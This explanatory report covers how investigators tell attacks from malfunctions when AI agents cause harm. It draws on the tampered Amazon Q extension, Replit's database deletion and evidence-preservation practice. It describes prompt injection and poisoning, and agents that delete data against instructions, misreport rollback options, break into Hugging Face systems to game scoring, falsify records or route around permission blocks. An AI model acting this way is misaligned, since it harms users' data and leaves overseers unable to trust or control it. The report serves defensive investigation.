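# Telling attack from malfunction when an AI agent causes harm

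## What has to be decided, and why it matters

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, software carries the action out through a tool such as a command line or a database connection, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies and individuals give agents access to code, email, cloud accounts and customer records, so an agent can delete data, leak it or break into someone else's system. Whoever investigates such an event has to decide whether it was an attack, meaning that a person intended the harm and caused it by steering or tampering with the agent, or a malfunction, meaning that nobody intended the harm, whatever the technical cause.

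In July 2025, an attack and a malfunction involving coding agents occurred within days of each other. In the attack, an outsider added an instruction to delete files to a coding agent's software. In the malfunction, a coding agent deleted a database even though its user had told it not to make any changes.

### Amazon Q and Replit

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs as an extension in the code editor Visual Studio Code. On 13 July an outsider committed a prompt to the extension's public code repository, along with a build script that would copy the prompt into the product only when AWS built a release. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, based on public commit records, dates the release of the tampered version, 1.84.0, to 17 July and its clean replacement to 19 July. The prompt told the agent that its goal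 was "to clean a system to a near-factory state", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The full text, which the security company Koi published, told the agent to start with the user's home directory, then find the AWS login profiles on the machine and use them to shut down servers, empty storage and delete user accounts, logging the deletions as it went. The extension would have started the assistant with permission to use every tool without asking for confirmation.

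AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token with too wide a scope let the intruder commit the code. According to AWS, the code shipped to users, but a syntax error kept it from executing, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment. McLaughlin reported in The Information that the company said no customers lost data. Koi's post says the attack "worked", but this means only that a public release contained the instructions, and the post names no victim.

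The other incident did end in a deletion. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an application with the agent of Replit, a browser-based programming platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any changes. According to SaaStr, development and production shared a single database, and the agent ran destructive commands on it after some queries returned no results. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. None of these accounts mentions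 an outsider or a planted text, and *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, an update to the network company Cisco's taxonomy of AI risks, classifies the case as excessive agency, "without an attacker or exploit".

The public explanation of *why* the Replit agent did it is less well supported, because much of it comes from the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces the exchange in which Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent agreed, and later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Lemkin's question already contained most of the answer, and the same agent had been wrong about the rollback. A model's account of its earlier actions is also generated text, so it can give an investigator a lead but can't settle the cause.

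Suppose both incidents had ended in permanent loss. A developer with the tampered Amazon Q would have found an emptied home directory and missing cloud servers. The cloud logs would have shown ordinary deletion commands, run under the developer's own credentials by an assistant the developer had deliberately installed. The transcript (the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs) would probably have opened with a plain request to clean the system, where the user's request normally appears. The planted text contained no instruction to ignore earlier instructions or to send data to a stranger. Someone reading only the transcript could reasonably conclude that the developer had asked for a clean-up and the agent had deleted more than the developer intended. The evidence of an outsider was in the extension's package and the repository's commit history, where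 people are unlikely to look first.

At Replit, too, an investigator would have found valid access, ordinary database commands and an agent that its user had chosen. In his first post about the loss, Lemkin seemed somewhat unsure whether Replit had deleted the database between two sessions. The deletions alone look much the same in the two cases. The difference lies earlier, in whether there was an instruction to delete.

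### How an agent comes to act

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The program around the model assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the working directory, and finally the request. The model responds with a tool call, a command to display the README. The program runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the model now has the instructions, the request, its own earlier call and the text of the file in a single sequence. It uses that sequence to pick its next action, which might be to write the diagram. The cycle can run hundreds of times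 for one request and stops when the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call.

The model's context is all the text available to it when it chooses an action. Tool output is whatever a tool returns, which here is the contents of the README.

Codex labels this text. Each message in the initial prompt carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and tool output is marked separately. But the labels reach the model as more text in the same stream. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases. A programmer can use a parameterised query to pass a database its query and its data separately, and the database engine will then never execute the data. A language model has no such separation, and predicts the next token, or fragment of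 text, from everything so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, the line and the recruiter's request arrive in the same form.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how far role labels fall short. The researchers trained classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical passages under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the labels' effect. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. Style determined what the model took a passage to be. The researchers found the same in other models when they put text that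 sounded like a user under a tool label.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that planted instructions can't be perfectly prevented when a model represents instructions and data in one shared space and nothing outside enforces a separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as still good engineering, but not a hard security boundary. An investigator therefore can't rule out a passage because it was labeled as data. Anything in the context might have prompted the action, regardless of who wrote it or why.

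### The candidate explanations

Suppose the agent in the README example, whose user wanted only a diagram, deletes the project's database. This could have happened in at least eight ways, some of which can combine.

An attacker may have put a line in the README telling the agent to delete the database. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls it indirect when the attacker supplies a web page, file or other outside material, and direct when the attacker is the user. The attacker may instead have used poisoning, which means tampering with tool outputs, stored memory or training data so that the agent later misbehaves. Poisoning doesn't require an instruction, because a false fact can be enough. If someone alters a record so that it describes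 the live database as a discarded test copy, the agent can delete it as part of routine cleanup. Poisoned memory can cause the same deletion weeks later, in a session the attacker never touched. Tampering with training data leaves even less evidence in the session, since the model may already have learned to delete data whenever some harmless-looking phrase appears.

The user can also cause the harm, either maliciously, by asking the agent to delete data, or carelessly, by giving it broad access and not checking what it proposes to do. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, seems to describe a careless user. During a server migration, an assistant deleted a site's production infrastructure and its backups, which the entry attributes to overreliance and weak safeguards. An AI system wrote the entry's summary,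 so it is fair evidence that the incident happened but poor evidence of why.

Innocent text can affect an agent exactly as planted text does. The README might contain a maintainer's note, meant for human colleagues, to reset the database before running the tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a controlled demonstration in which the coding tool Cursor loaded a file of working instructions along with a developer's ticket. The agent trusted both equally and already had the credentials to act on either. Chhabra and colleagues count cases without an adversary, including badly worded requests, as "unintentional" prompt injection. That definition is too broad to be useful here, because most readers will assume there was an attacker if an investigator reports an injection.

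An agent can misread a request even when there is no stray text to mislead it. If a user asks it to clear out the old tables, for example, it may misjudge which ones are old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes a deletion at a software company to the misinterpretation of a routine task. In Techzine's report of the founder's account, the agent ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment, set about fixing it unasked, and used an access token that was meant for a limited function but gave far broader access. That sounds more like going beyond the task than misunderstanding it. These two short public accounts differ on the cause even though neither involves an attacker.

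The remaining two explanations lie in the agent's own conduct. Goal drift is a change in what the agent pursues that no identifiable outside instruction explains. Over a long session, the agent might go from working on the diagram to reorganising the project, and then extend the reorganisation to the database. Reward hacking is pursuing the appearance or measure of success instead of the task the user meant. For example, an agent whose work has to pass a set of tests might delete the records that make the tests fail.

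### Cause, authorisation and intent

After an incident, people tend to ask three questions together: what caused the action, whether anyone had authorised it, and whether anyone intended the harm. The answers can vary independently, and only intent distinguishes an attack from a malfunction.

An investigator could establish exactly what caused the agent to delete the data and still not know whether the event was an attack or a malfunction. The attacker's line in the README and the maintainer's note could be identical word for word, in which case the model would have the same context and follow the same route from reading to deleting. Similarly, the false record that describes a live database as a test copy could be a clerical error. Finding the text that triggered the deletion narrows the search to whoever wrote it, and the verdict then depends on facts about that person.

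Authorisation means what the user or operator permitted the agent to do, whether stated or fairly implied. It is easily confused with technical access. The PocketOS token gave access to the database, but its owner never meant it to be used to delete one. Replit's agent could reach production data that Lemkin had told it to leave alone. Both agents acted without authorisation, but nobody appears to have intended the losses. By contrast, an administrator who is entitled to delete customer records might, on leaving the company, tell an agent to delete them all out of spite. That would be an attack, even though the agent did what an entitled user told it to do. Authorisation therefore does not separate attacks from malfunctions, though it matters a good deal in deciding whether the agent itself needs fixing.

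Even authorisation can be hard to establish from published accounts. SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters and connects them with the code freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin giving the same number right after a passage about a database of 4,000 invented people, which the agent had also created. The warnings may have covered both, but we would need the transcript to know which prohibition was in force when the agent deleted the records.

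Intent is the hardest to establish, even when the intruder is known. SC Media, citing 404 Media, reports that the person behind the Amazon Q prompt called it "a wiper designed to be defective" and said they planted it as a warning, to see whether Amazon would own up. If that is true, the intruder wanted to embarrass Amazon but did not want any files deleted. The intrusion was still a deliberate attack on AWS, but if the code had run, the attacker would not have wanted the resulting loss of files. There is reason to doubt the statement, because the person it helps most made it after the fact, and the prompt contains instructions to delete everything. A syntax error is equally consistent with a deliberate defect and an ordinary mistake.

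This report counts harm as an attack only if a person intended it, because prosecution, lawsuits and the search for an accomplice all need a person as their target. According to Cisco, in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation got around network controls and compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent reviewers found that many of the agents had recognised the activity as out of scope and kept looking for ways to influence the evaluation's scoring. Hugging Face's logs would presumably have looked like those of any other break-in. Whether the agents' recognition amounts to intent of their own is a fair philosophical question, but under this report's definition the break-in was a malfunction, which does not imply that it was mild.

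### What depends on the answer

The two incidents of 2025 required almost entirely different responses. After the intrusion, AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution. It also told customers to stop using all installed copies of 1.84.0, including derivatives. An intrusion requires isolating the repository, the build process and anything else the stolen access could reach, and Zenity Labs still listed as an open question whether the same person had done something similar elsewhere. Replit had no intruder to shut out, so the urgent step was to cut the agent off from production data. The lasting repair was to separate the development and production databases, which Masad announced along with better rollback and a planning-only mode. *Data recovery*, a page in Replit's current documentation, describes separate recovery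 methods for the two databases.

Neither company's repair would have fixed the other's problem. New credentials would not have protected Lemkin's records, and separate databases would not have removed the planted prompt from the extension. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do, and some of these help in both situations. A firm block on deletion, for example, would work whether an attacker or a misreading led the agent to try it. Investigators can put such limits in place on the first day, before they decide whether the cause was an attack or a malfunction.

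Who needs to be notified also depends on whether the cause was an attack or a malfunction. A tampered release concerns everyone who installed it, and AWS published a bulletin and a vulnerability number so that they could check. A malfunction in one customer's project concerns that customer first, then anyone whose records it touched, and then the vendor's other customers if they share the flaw, as Replit's did while one database served both development and production. Legal reporting duties may also differ.

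Liability may also depend on whether the harm came from an attack or a malfunction, though the law varies from place to place. After an attack, the culprit may be beyond reach, and the injured party may then turn to the vendor whose token let the culprit in. After a malfunction, the vendor and user argue over what the vendor promised and how much care the user took. SaaStr begins to make that argument in its account, asking "Our fault?" about the shared database and answering that nobody there had imagined such a design.

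A company that mistakes an attack for a malfunction may restore its data and adjust the agent's permissions but leave the intruder with access. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will spend the first days after the incident looking for an attacker who doesn't exist, quite possibly with the agent still connected to the database.

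## Preserving the evidence, and what the logs leave out

Some of the evidence that separates an attack from a malfunction lasts only seconds, and people rushing to limit the damage can easily destroy much of the rest. Responders therefore first need to stop the agent in a way that preserves its state.

### The first hours

The safest order is to cut the agent off from the network, freeze it, copy its data, and only then shut it down. An unsigned playbook from AI Investigations (2026) gives roughly this sequence. A suspended process keeps its memory, and an administrator can pause a virtual machine and take a snapshot of it. Responders should kill the process only if nothing else can stop the harm, and they should record the time and who made the decision. They also need to look for scheduled tasks and sub-agents that the agent left running, and for any accounts or keys it created. Someone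 using an agent that another company hosts usually can't freeze it, but they can revoke its access, export the session and ask the company to preserve the rest.

*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), a set of slides on what AWS's incident response team sees among customers, warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems downstream of it and that improvised containment can cause more damage than the attacker. Saul recommends working out beforehand what each component supports and who has the authority to switch it off.

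Containment can also erase the evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, advises responders to make forensic copies before they contain an incident. But the table that gives this advice first lists resetting the agent's memory and purging its conversation history as containment measures. A responder who followed the table in order would wipe a possibly poisoned memory before anyone had copied it. Lemkin's rollback recovered the Replit records, but a team that rolls back a database without first copying the damaged version may also overwrite traces of what the agent did.

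Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run the model comes first, since the next request may overwrite it. Next are the context, tool requests and responses in transit, the memory of the machine that runs the agent, logs, document stores, the agent's saved memory, the model's weights, and finally its training data. They say to collect the most short-lived evidence within reach first, even if something more durable would prove more. The model's developer usually holds the durable evidence, and the injured party can often reach the short-lived evidence only if it had already switched on logging. Saul similarly notes that prompt logs and agent traces do not exist unless someone collected them before the incident.

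### What to save, and what becomes untestable without it

For the agent that deleted the project's database when its user wanted a diagram, the most important thing to save is the full context at each step. A copy from the end of the session may not be enough, because the program around the model may have trimmed or summarised earlier text by then. Without the full context, nobody can test whether the agent deleted the database because of a planted line in the README or a maintainer's innocent note. Nor can anyone test whether it simply misread the request, because that explanation depends on showing that nothing else in the context called for a deletion. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They warn that manipulated context may exist only briefly, and they recommend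 storing all of it in a tamper-proof format.

Investigators need tool outputs exactly as the agent received them. A README that is clean today may not have been clean when the agent read it, and whoever wrote a false database record may since have corrected it. Without the original output, investigators can't test for poisoning through tool outputs.

To tell poisoned memory from an agent's own error, an investigator needs a record of how the memory changed as well as a copy of it. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording every read and write, and keeping a full copy of any memory the agent can change. A copy alone might show a note that the database is disposable, while the record of writes would show whether the note came from an outsider's document, from the user, or from a mistake the agent made three weeks earlier.

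The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can cause misbehaviour that nothing in the user's session explains. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. Besides the system prompt, investigators should save the installed software, including extensions, because in the Amazon Q case the instruction arrived inside the product. If both are lost, investigators can't test whether someone tampered with the product or its developer made a mistake.

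Investigators need the exact model version to check whether someone tampered with the training data or an update changed the model's behaviour. After OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, even the company had trouble identifying which of several changes was responsible. An investigator who doesn't know which version was running can't begin to answer that question. Sampling settings, such as the temperature and the random seed, control the randomness in the model's choices. They matter mostly for rerunning the agent, because without them it is hard to test whether the deletion happened by chance.

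To test whether someone other than the agent caused the harm, investigators need to know which credentials were used. Someone with a stolen access token could have deleted the database directly while the agent was drawing its diagram. Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of the identity behind each tool call, including whether the agent was using a particular person's access or its own account. They also distinguish the autonomy the designers intended from the autonomy the agent had in practice. If a person pressed "approve" before the deletion, a careless or malicious user becomes a serious possible cause, and investigators need the approvals and the original request to test that explanation.

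When several agents work together, the instruction to delete may have come from another agent. If the messages between them are lost, investigators can't tell whether one agent passed on an attacker's text, misunderstood its task, or garbled a harmless request.

The agent's written reasoning bears most directly on goal drift and reward hacking. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also caution that written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the action. Without the reasoning, these two explanations are much harder to test, but preserving it won't settle whether either is correct.

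### Causes, information and public reports

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its user and tools.
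- Contextual factors come from the particular use. A task may be vague, a tool may have more access than it needs, or a web page may be false or malicious.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs, in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The label describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent thinks as people do.

For each group, they list information that could test it. For system factors, this is system prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation and change logs. For contextual factors, it is the user's prompts, the outside material the agent read, and details of its tools, including their versions, errors and stored data. For cognitive errors, it is the model's reasoning, responses and actions, which also help test the other two groups. Seeds, version numbers and access to the model mainly help investigators reconstruct the incident.

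Under this proposal, a report would contain redacted logs, the exact model and system version, runtime details that aren't sensitive, and a description of the tools. Developers and deployers would keep the rest for investigators: the complete logs, records of changes to the training data and scaffolding, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

This list is good for finding a cause, but its three groups don't separate attacks from malfunctions. System factors include both poisoned training data and data that is merely misleading, and contextual factors include both prompt injections and poor documentation. Pustozerova and colleagues, who start from security incidents, come closer to separating the two. They add memory reads and writes, a record of which person or agent delegated each task, and the full provenance of outside data.

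Public reports rarely contain any of this. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened but not why the model followed the instructions. It may have mistaken them for a trusted request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences to tell which happened.

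Incident databases can't supply the missing evidence, because they depend on news articles and voluntary submissions. Developers hold the sensitive material and have little incentive to publish it. Readers of the OECD's entry on the PocketOS deletion, for example, have no transcript to check its stated cause against.

### What deployed agents log

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. They separate metadata, such as times and costs, from the inputs and results of each operation, and treat reasoning and permissions as further categories. A log might record that the agent opened the README at 10:02 and that the call succeeded, but omit the file's contents.

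The audit logs of some widely used products record metadata about an interaction but not its text. Microsoft's audit logs for Microsoft 365 Copilot record who started an interaction, when and where, and which files or emails Copilot accessed. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft warns that the audit logs contain only an identifier for the transcript, and that a separate product "attempts to retrieve" the text. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* describes guidance from June 2026 that directs investigators to other tools for prompts, responses and memory. The guidance treats an alert for a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions, as a potential signal and not a confirmed attack. Investigators can use the metadata to find a document that may have steered an agent, but they need the text to decide whether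 it did.

Logs from automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, have a similar gap. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of such logs, includes runs whose logs give the path and size of the prompt file but not the full prompt. In one of these runs, a permission rule blocked the agent's command for publishing a summary. The agent wrote that it would use a different approach, and then reported success. Without the full prompt, a reader who sees the workaround in the log can't tell whether the instructions allowed it.

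Saul reports that AWS customers generally lack prompt logs, model version histories and traces of agents' decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents, using public information. Ten provided detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Developers may well store more than they show, but customers of many of these products would have to ask the developer for the evidence needed to distinguish goal drift from a planted instruction.

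Fuller logging is possible. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a system for auditing agents that saves the complete context before every model call, along with the exact request sent to the provider, every tool call, each use of memory and all changes to files. It records these through an extension that the agent cannot see. But this is a research setting, where nobody has to worry about the privacy of customers' emails or the cost of storing them.

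### Evidence that changes or expires

Even a careful log may record only the address of a web page, not the text the agent read. The owner can edit the page later, and an attacker can remove a planted line once it has worked. Document stores also change as people add, remove or re-index files, so a copy made a week later may not match what the agent searched. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the version of any outside data, or the data itself if it has no version.

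Logs also expire. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected violations of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If an attacker poisons an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in August, a log kept for 180 days will include the agent's action but not the poisoning.

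The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, although the EU has postponed the requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't prescribe specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also note that six months may pass before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually.

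Keeping logs longer can conflict with privacy. An email agent's context contains other people's emails, and data-protection law limits how much of that a company may keep. Publishing too much can also help an attacker, who could provoke an incident to force confidential material into a report. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company stores from the part it discloses. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, which a company could extend when an incident needs investigation or when the agent handles something risky, such as financial decisions.

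The model itself may no longer be available when an investigation begins. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a provider may update or retire a model without notice, and that investigators cannot verify which version took a past action. Recording the name a customer requested doesn't solve this, because the model behind that name may change. The auditing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records both the requested name and the name the provider reports, which helps but still depends on the provider reporting accurately.

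METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that evidence can be incomplete even when a developer cooperates. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the Hugging Face intrusion with a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of the agents' activity, and none had timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

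### Evidence in several hands

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show what happens when different parties hold different evidence. A financial advisory firm's agent starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the prompts, the document store and the tool records, and it finds that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model's provider has the weights and training data, and links the steering to poisoned training examples. A regulator has only the outputs and what the others choose to hand over. The provider has already updated the model by the time the regulator investigates.

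The firm could not have found this attack from its own records, however carefully it kept them, and might reasonably have concluded that the cause was a malfunction. According to the paper, no standard procedure exists for getting such evidence from a provider, so it is worth asking the provider early, in writing, to preserve it, even when the cause looks obvious. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes a similar division in tools for building business agents, where the platform and its customer each build part of the agent and neither can fully see the other's part.

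### Records an agent can alter

METR found that agents had falsified records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale as far as it could detect. When an agent could have altered the logs itself, investigators can't safely infer that a human intruder was covering their tracks, as they might in an ordinary break-in. A falsified record alone also doesn't show whether anyone was directing the agent.

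The remedy is to write logs where the agent can't reach them. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems of several agents, requires logs to be captured outside the agents' sphere of influence and gives everyone who uses the sealed record read-only access. For example, a separate service could copy each request and response that passes between the agent and its tools, and store the copies under credentials the agent never holds. The database, the cloud provider and the web server also keep logs, which CoSAI recommends collecting. If the transcript shows a harmless query at the moment the database recorded a deletion, the investigator knows that one of the two records needs explaining.

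The holders in this table are the usual ones, and a contract or a particular product may put the evidence elsewhere.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can help decide |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and approvals | User, deployer | Whether the user asked for the harm or approved it |
| Full context at each step | Deployer or agent's developer | Whether any text called for the action |
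| Tool outputs as received | Deployer, sometimes the tool provider | Whether the agent acted on planted, false or innocent material |
| Memory, with its reads and writes | Deployer or agent's developer | Whether an earlier session supplied the cause, and who wrote it |
| System prompt and installed software | Agent's developer, deployer | Whether someone tampered with the product or its developer made a mistake |
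| Model version, weights and training data | Model provider | Whether tampered training or an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Sampling settings | Deployer, model provider | How far chance could account for the action |
| Credentials and permissions for each call | Deployer, tool or cloud provider | Whether the agent or someone else acted, and with whose access |
| Messages between agents | Deployer, or several operators | Whether another agent passed on the instruction |
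| Written reasoning | Model provider, sometimes the user | Whether goal drift or reward hacking is plausible, though not conclusively |
| Separate logs from databases and servers | Tool or cloud provider | Whether the agent's transcript is accurate |

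## Reading the record for the source of the action

Investigators can learn a lot from a good transcript before they rerun anything. They can read the reasoning the agent wrote as it worked, ask the agent to explain itself, give the transcript to another model, or use a tool that traces a harmful action back to the text behind it. These methods can often find where a run went wrong, but they are much worse at showing whether someone made it go wrong.

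### The reasoning written before the action

Many agents write out reasoning before they act, and it can explain conduct that would otherwise make little sense. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' task was to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves they got in. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, they worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything, yet they went on to attack Hugging Face. METR could explain the attack because it had the agents' raw reasoning, which showed they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for information about the scorer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

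A model's reasoning also helps produce what it does next. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious entry, such as Albert Einstein. The obvious entries appeared in over 99% of lists without the insertion and 7% to 44% of lists with it, depending on the model and the wording. If an agent's reasoning contains a plan to delete a database, the plan probably contributed to the deletion.

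Omissions from the reasoning are a harder problem. Researchers usually test for them by giving a model a hint and, if its answer changes, checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. As *Mind the GAP* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning can be systematically unfaithful, and Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases.

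Such tests commonly put the hint in the user's message, whereas planted text usually reaches an agent through a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in 15 open-weight models. For example, a model might be asked about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with an identically worded clue to the user's politics in either the user's message or a tool output. The clue was either a summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. Among answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this decision less often when the clue came through a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded it less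 often when it had to infer the user's views.

Some of those answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, and a political preference is very different from an instruction to delete files, so the exact figures won't carry over to incidents. But the direction of the result is a problem for investigators, because prompt injection and poisoned records arrive by the route on which reasoning was least complete. A false record that describes a live database as a test copy also contains no instruction for the agent to mention, since it works through what the agent infers from it. Prompting didn't reliably solve the problem. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points, and asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed it in only seven of the 15.

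Even when the reasoning contains the decision, a reader may miss it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, studied agents that had read planted instructions in simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks. They gave other models part of an agent's reasoning and asked how likely the agent was to obey the planted instruction. They also resampled the rest of the run many times to estimate how much the partial reasoning had already settled, which limits how well any reader could predict the outcome. Two cheaper models fell significantly short of this limit in all 15 comparisons, while stronger models did so in only 3 of 18. The cheaper models mostly picked up how risky the situation was and missed what the particular agent was about to do. All of these models were also shown the planted instruction, which an investigator would still be trying to find.

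Some agents write no reasoning. Jia and colleagues turned off reasoning in Qwen3-8B and looked at the runs in which the agent followed the planted text. It did so in the same step that it read the text in 29% of those banking runs and 66% of those messaging runs. The tool output just before the harmful action is therefore a sensible place to look first, though the text responsible may well be earlier in the record.

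A recorded reason is therefore much more useful than a missing one. If the agent cites a line in the README in its reasoning before deleting the database, the investigator has a strong lead, but the README could still be responsible even if the agent never mentions it.

### The explanation afterwards

After an incident, people naturally ask the agent why it did what it did. Hao and colleagues asked models why Einstein was missing from their lists, and knew the true reason because they had inserted it. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the rate at which the models acknowledged reasons of this kind was 1.0% for Qwen3-8B, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 17.9% for Qwen3-235B. When the reason was more respectable, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, the rates rose to 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. Otherwise the models tended to make up an acceptable-sounding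 reason, such as that Einstein overshadowed the other scientists.

These rates are probably somewhat low, because the researchers applied a strict standard for what counted as an acknowledgement and seem to have questioned every run with an insertion, including those in which the model had listed the obvious entry anyway. But these choices don't easily explain why Qwen3-235B acknowledged the respectable reason about four times as often as the ugly one. In a real incident, an investigator most needs to know the ugly reasons.

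An apology is also weak evidence because it would probably look much the same whatever the cause. Suppose one agent deletes a database because of a line an attacker put in a README, and another deletes it after misreading the request. Each agent then has the deletion in its context and an angry user who blames it and asks why the data is gone. Either could reply that it panicked and ignored its instructions, as Replit's agent told Lemkin. A general confession like this doesn't help to decide between the two explanations, because it is no more likely under one than under the other.

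An agent can also attribute its action to the wrong person. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) is a defence in which a model reviews an agent's risky actions. It warns the model that agents sometimes follow an instruction in retrieved data but say the value they used came from the user's prompt. An investigator who accepted such an account would conclude that the user had asked for the harm.

Asking the agent why it acted is still worthwhile, because its answer may contain something the investigator can check. If the agent replies that it was following an instruction in the README to reset the database, the investigator can look for that instruction, whereas a reply that it made a catastrophic error of judgement contains nothing to check.

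### Asking another model to read the run

METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each, so it had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. In a version of this task called failure attribution, a model is given the record of a failed run and must identify the decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines that step as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

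The first well-known test of this, Who&When, appeared in 2025 with 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The best method in the original tests picked the exact step in about 14% of cases. Newer models do hardly any better if they simply read the run from start to finish. Deng and colleagues got 15% to 18% with three models from 2026. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no steady improvement with model size. On the shorter runs, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than one with 0.5 billion.

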